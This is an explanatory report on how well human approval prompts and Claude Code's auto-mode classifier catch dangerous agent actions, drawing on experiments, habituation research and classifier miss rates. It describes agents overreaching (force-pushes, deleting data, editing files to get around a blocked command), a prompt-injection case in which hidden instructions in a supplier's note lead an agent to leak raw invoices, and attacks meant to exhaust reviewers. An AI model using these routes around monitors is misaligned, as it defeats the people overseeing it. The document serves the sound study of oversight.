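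Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment, for which the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to take part in a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. They worked in a test environment and answered the agent's approval prompts. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

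Anthropic ran the same commands through auto mode, a feature of Claude Code in which a separate AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions instead of the user. The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The classifier caught 800 that the testers approved, and the testers caught 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

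| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With the classifier alone, 116 dangerous commands would have run. If the tester could also block commands, 110 would have run, raising the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, users would have to answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous command they caught.

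The testers and the classifier also tended to miss the same commands. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that the classifier caught, but only 5.2% of those it missed. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have blocked about 16 of the classifier's 116 misses instead of 6.

How many commands are stopped depends heavily on who has the final say. If the testers could have overruled the classifier and had made the same choices, only the 137 commands that both blocked would have been stopped. A person who knew that the classifier had blocked a command would probably look at it more closely, but this is not an established finding.

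The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same. Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized when the dangerous commands appeared, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

### How far the result carries over

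The testers had little reason to be careful, because the code wasn't theirs and they would have lost nothing if the agent had wiped it. A developer whose own database was at risk might read the prompt properly, though perhaps not under a deadline. Anthropic also sells Claude Code and benefits if customers accept fewer interruptions.

The comparison also leaves out false alarms. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053 dangerous ones, with no penalty for blocking safe ones. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

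No outside team seems to have repeated the experiment, but Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, got a much better result from people with no software background. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass. Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that overstepped.

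Yan's participants had an easier job. The prompts described each action in plain language, participants only had to supervise the assistant, and more than a third of the prompts concerned an action they should have questioned. The whole session took about 11 minutes. Anthropic's 13.6% comes from people who were busy with other work and saw one dangerous prompt among many routine ones, so it isn't a general measure of human attention. But those conditions are closer to how people normally use a programming agent, and even in Yan's easier conditions, participants let 40% of the overreaching actions through.

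Yan also tried two ways of asking people less often. In one group, a model approved eight of the required actions itself and referred the other ten actions to the participant, including all seven overreaching ones. Participants still approved 46% of the overreaching actions. This casts doubt on whether people would make good use of a right to overrule a classifier. However, 18 prompts are probably too few to tire anyone, so the study could not show much benefit from cutting them.

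The other group wrote its own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions to the approval prompts. At those prompts, they approved 67% of the overreaching actions. People in all three groups said they felt highly in control.

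Anthropic also has some evidence from real use. A model graded the harm in sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. These were real projects, which answers one objection to the experiment. But users chose their own mode, and the percentages depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If the systems flagged harmless sessions more often in auto mode, auto mode would look safer than it is.

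### What a 97% approval rate means

Claude Code's users approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic thinks this high rate suggests that many users approve by reflex, though it acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether people catch dangerous actions. Suppose 10 prompts in 1,000 are dangerous. A perfectly attentive user would refuse those 10 and approve 99% of the prompts. A user who refused 30 prompts at random would approve 97%, which looks more cautious, but would on average catch less than one of the 10. To tell these users apart, we have to know which prompts were dangerous, as Anthropic did in its experiment.

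When the agent presents a plan instead of a single command, users reject it 39% of the time. A plan explains what the agent intends to do, and people often have opinions about that. The rejection rate suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a dangerous step, because rejecting a plan can simply mean asking for a different approach.

Many users turn off some or all approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or poorly informed user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had set the agent to run without asking. In 31, including some of those 80,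 the prompt gave the user too little information. For instance, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

### Habituation and automation bias

People respond less and less to something that keeps happening without consequences, which psychologists call habituation. Approving a prompt is the right answer nearly every time, so users learn to expect that, and after a few hundred prompts they may click before reading the command. Wang and colleagues compare this to browser security warnings, citing research in which users clicked through more than 90% of one common type.

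People who do read the prompt can still trust the agent's proposal too readily because of automation bias. An engineer might see the name orders_test, wonder briefly about the recent entries, and assume the agent has already checked them.

The share of dangerous commands that testers caught in Anthropic's experiment fell from 17% to 5%, which looks like habituation. But they missed about 83% even early in a session, before they had seen many prompts. They may have become habituated by other software, trusted the agent too much, or not understood the commands. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, which need different remedies. Fewer prompts might reduce habituation but would not help someone who can't tell what a command does.

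Adding prompts can even make oversight worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a system that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. The second can be less safe because its routine questions use up attention that the person needs to catch a dangerous action. An attacker could exploit this. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Google DeepMind work that anticipates attacks designed to wear reviewers down, or to show them harmless-looking summaries that they will trust.

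Some companies have considered using people's past approvals to decide which actions to allow in future. Habituation is a problem here too. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) warns that a long run of approvals may come from habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the work, so a system that took it as a sign of growing trust would give standing permission for kinds of action that users had approved carelessly.

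### A prompt that states the consequence

Another approach is to improve what people read before they approve an action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested this on actions that look harmless by themselves. In one example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so nothing in the request reveals that the file contains raw invoices.

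Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. Each volunteer saw one of four kinds of prompt:

| What the prompt showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
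| The same facts, with the consequence summed up | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

In the invoice example, the summary states that the agent built the attachment from raw invoice rows and that sending it would pass those rows to the auditor. The summary doesn't label this a violation, so the reader has to make that judgement, and it links to the supporting log entries so the reader can check its account. Both features are meant to limit automation bias.

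Most of the improvement came from giving people the information, whether as a log or a summary. Only 20 people used each version, so it is uncertain whether the summary helped more than the log. After statistical adjustment, the summary's effect compared with the log could plausibly range from 20 percentage points fewer harmful approvals to 4 points more. When the problem depended on a chain of earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with each version.

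The study provides little evidence about habituation, because half the requests were harmful and nobody answered more than a dozen, not counting two practice requests. It also tested only correct summaries. If the software left out the raw invoices, a confident summary might lead people to approve a request they would otherwise have questioned. Hossain and colleagues recommend testing this next.

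Better prompts also take longer to read. At 100 prompts a day, reading the short descriptions would take about 27 minutes and the summaries about 55. Few developers would put up with that for long, so detailed prompts make most sense for a small number of important actions. For orders_test, the prompt could state when somebody last added data and whether a backup exists. *Let the Agent Do It?* similarly suggests showing users whether they could recover from an action. *Are You Sure?* (2026), a study of 303 people, found them widely susceptible to deception through an agent and recommends warnings that interrupt people and are easy to check.

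### How auto mode decides

Anthropic took most of these decisions away from the user. It released a preview of auto mode on 24 March 2026 and made the mode generally available on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). In August it became the default on the main individual and team plans. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the current documentation, lists it as the starting mode on every plan for interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor, if the software is up to date. Some sessions still start with manual approval, including those set up under US health-privacy rules and those that run without a user present. Users can switch modes, and an organisation can turn auto mode off.

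An action goes through these checks before it runs:

1. Claude Code applies any specific rules that the user has set. It suspends rules broad enough to let almost any code run.
2. It allows most reading of files, and most edits inside the project folder, without further review.
3. It sends nearly everything else to the classifier, including most shell commands and connections to the internet.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way, or asks the user.

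The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions other than simple lookups. Anthropic removes the agent's own explanations so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker might have hidden instructions.

The classifier would therefore not see the recent entries that made the agent hesitate over orders_test. It would probably still block the deletion, because its default rules cover deleting stored data that the agent didn't create and the user didn't name. The engineer asked only for the removal of "old test data" and didn't name orders_test.

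Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter gives a yes-or-no answer and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the model considers the same information again, this time reasoning step by step. In March 2026 Anthropic measured the effect of each stage:

| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, out of 10,000 real ones | 8.5% | 0.4% |
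| Overreaching actions missed, out of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |
| Simulated data thefts missed, out of 1,000 | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage cut needless blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that got through. Anthropic accepted more misses to reduce interruptions, much as Uber's engineers delayed emergency braking to avoid false alarms.

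If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code shows the user ordinary approval prompts again. Auto mode resumes once the user approves the prompted action. If the classifier returns no verdict, Claude Code blocks the action.

This fallback gives the decision to a person after the classifier has objected repeatedly. A user who still approves prompts out of habit would allow the action and restart auto mode with one click. But this prompt should stand out more than the fiftieth routine prompt did in Anthropic's experiment.

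### What the classifier misses

The 17% in the March evaluation is about nine of 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Either Anthropic's staff had refused the 52 actions or the company had identified them afterwards, so they are more realistic than commands written for a test.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but treated the action as one the user had agreed to. One user had told the agent to clean up a proposed code change, and the classifier took permission for that task as permission to do it with a force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. Wang and colleagues argue that no model can fully solve this problem because the user's request often leaves out the deciding information, so they consider human participation indispensable.

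In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on 128 requests they wrote so that the goal was clear but the exact target or the acceptable risk was not. They checked 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because 36.8% of all the actions were edits inside the project folder, which skip the classifier. Agents sometimes edited a file to achieve what a blocked or unavailable command would have done. Among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those that went too far and blocked 31.9% of the acceptable ones.

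Ji and colleagues don't think this contradicts Anthropic's 17%, because they made every request ambiguous on purpose. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since their test. During a two-week trial with the safety company Apollo Research, its miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Still, when an agent is given vague instructions, auto mode will probably do worse than the 89% in the August experiment, where the commands were clearly dangerous. Nobody has measured how well people do on Ji's tasks.

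Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. In March it wrote that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for somebody who checks every action carefully. The August experiment suggests that few people check this carefully when they face dozens of prompts, but it doesn't show how well an engineer would review one important change after setting aside time for it.

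### Watching and interrupting

Users can also supervise an agent by letting it work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compared new and experienced users of Claude Code, using data from before auto mode existed:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent ran without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
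| Turns in which the user interrupted the agent | 5% | About 9% |

A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. In the approval figures, new users had fewer than 50 previous sessions and experienced users had about 750.

Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users supervise the agent, with new users approving each step, and so rarely needing to interrupt, while experienced users let it run and watch for trouble. The company concludes that rules requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

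That interpretation is plausible, but experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Manual approval was the default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting that turns it off. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. In 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical information or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures show that experienced users pay attention to the work, but not whether they would catch a harmful command.

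Watching agents also gets harder as they work for longer. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes by January 2026. Someone who watches an agent for that long with nothing to do has much the same problem as a driver supervising an automated car.

Interrupting works best when the user can undo what the agent has already done. A developer who sees the agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but an agent may delete a database before anyone has read the command. Irreversible actions seem to be rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents built on Anthropic's models, the company's own AI classified only 0.8% as irreversible. If that is roughly right, an agent that asked for approval only before irreversible actions would ask about once every 125 actions.
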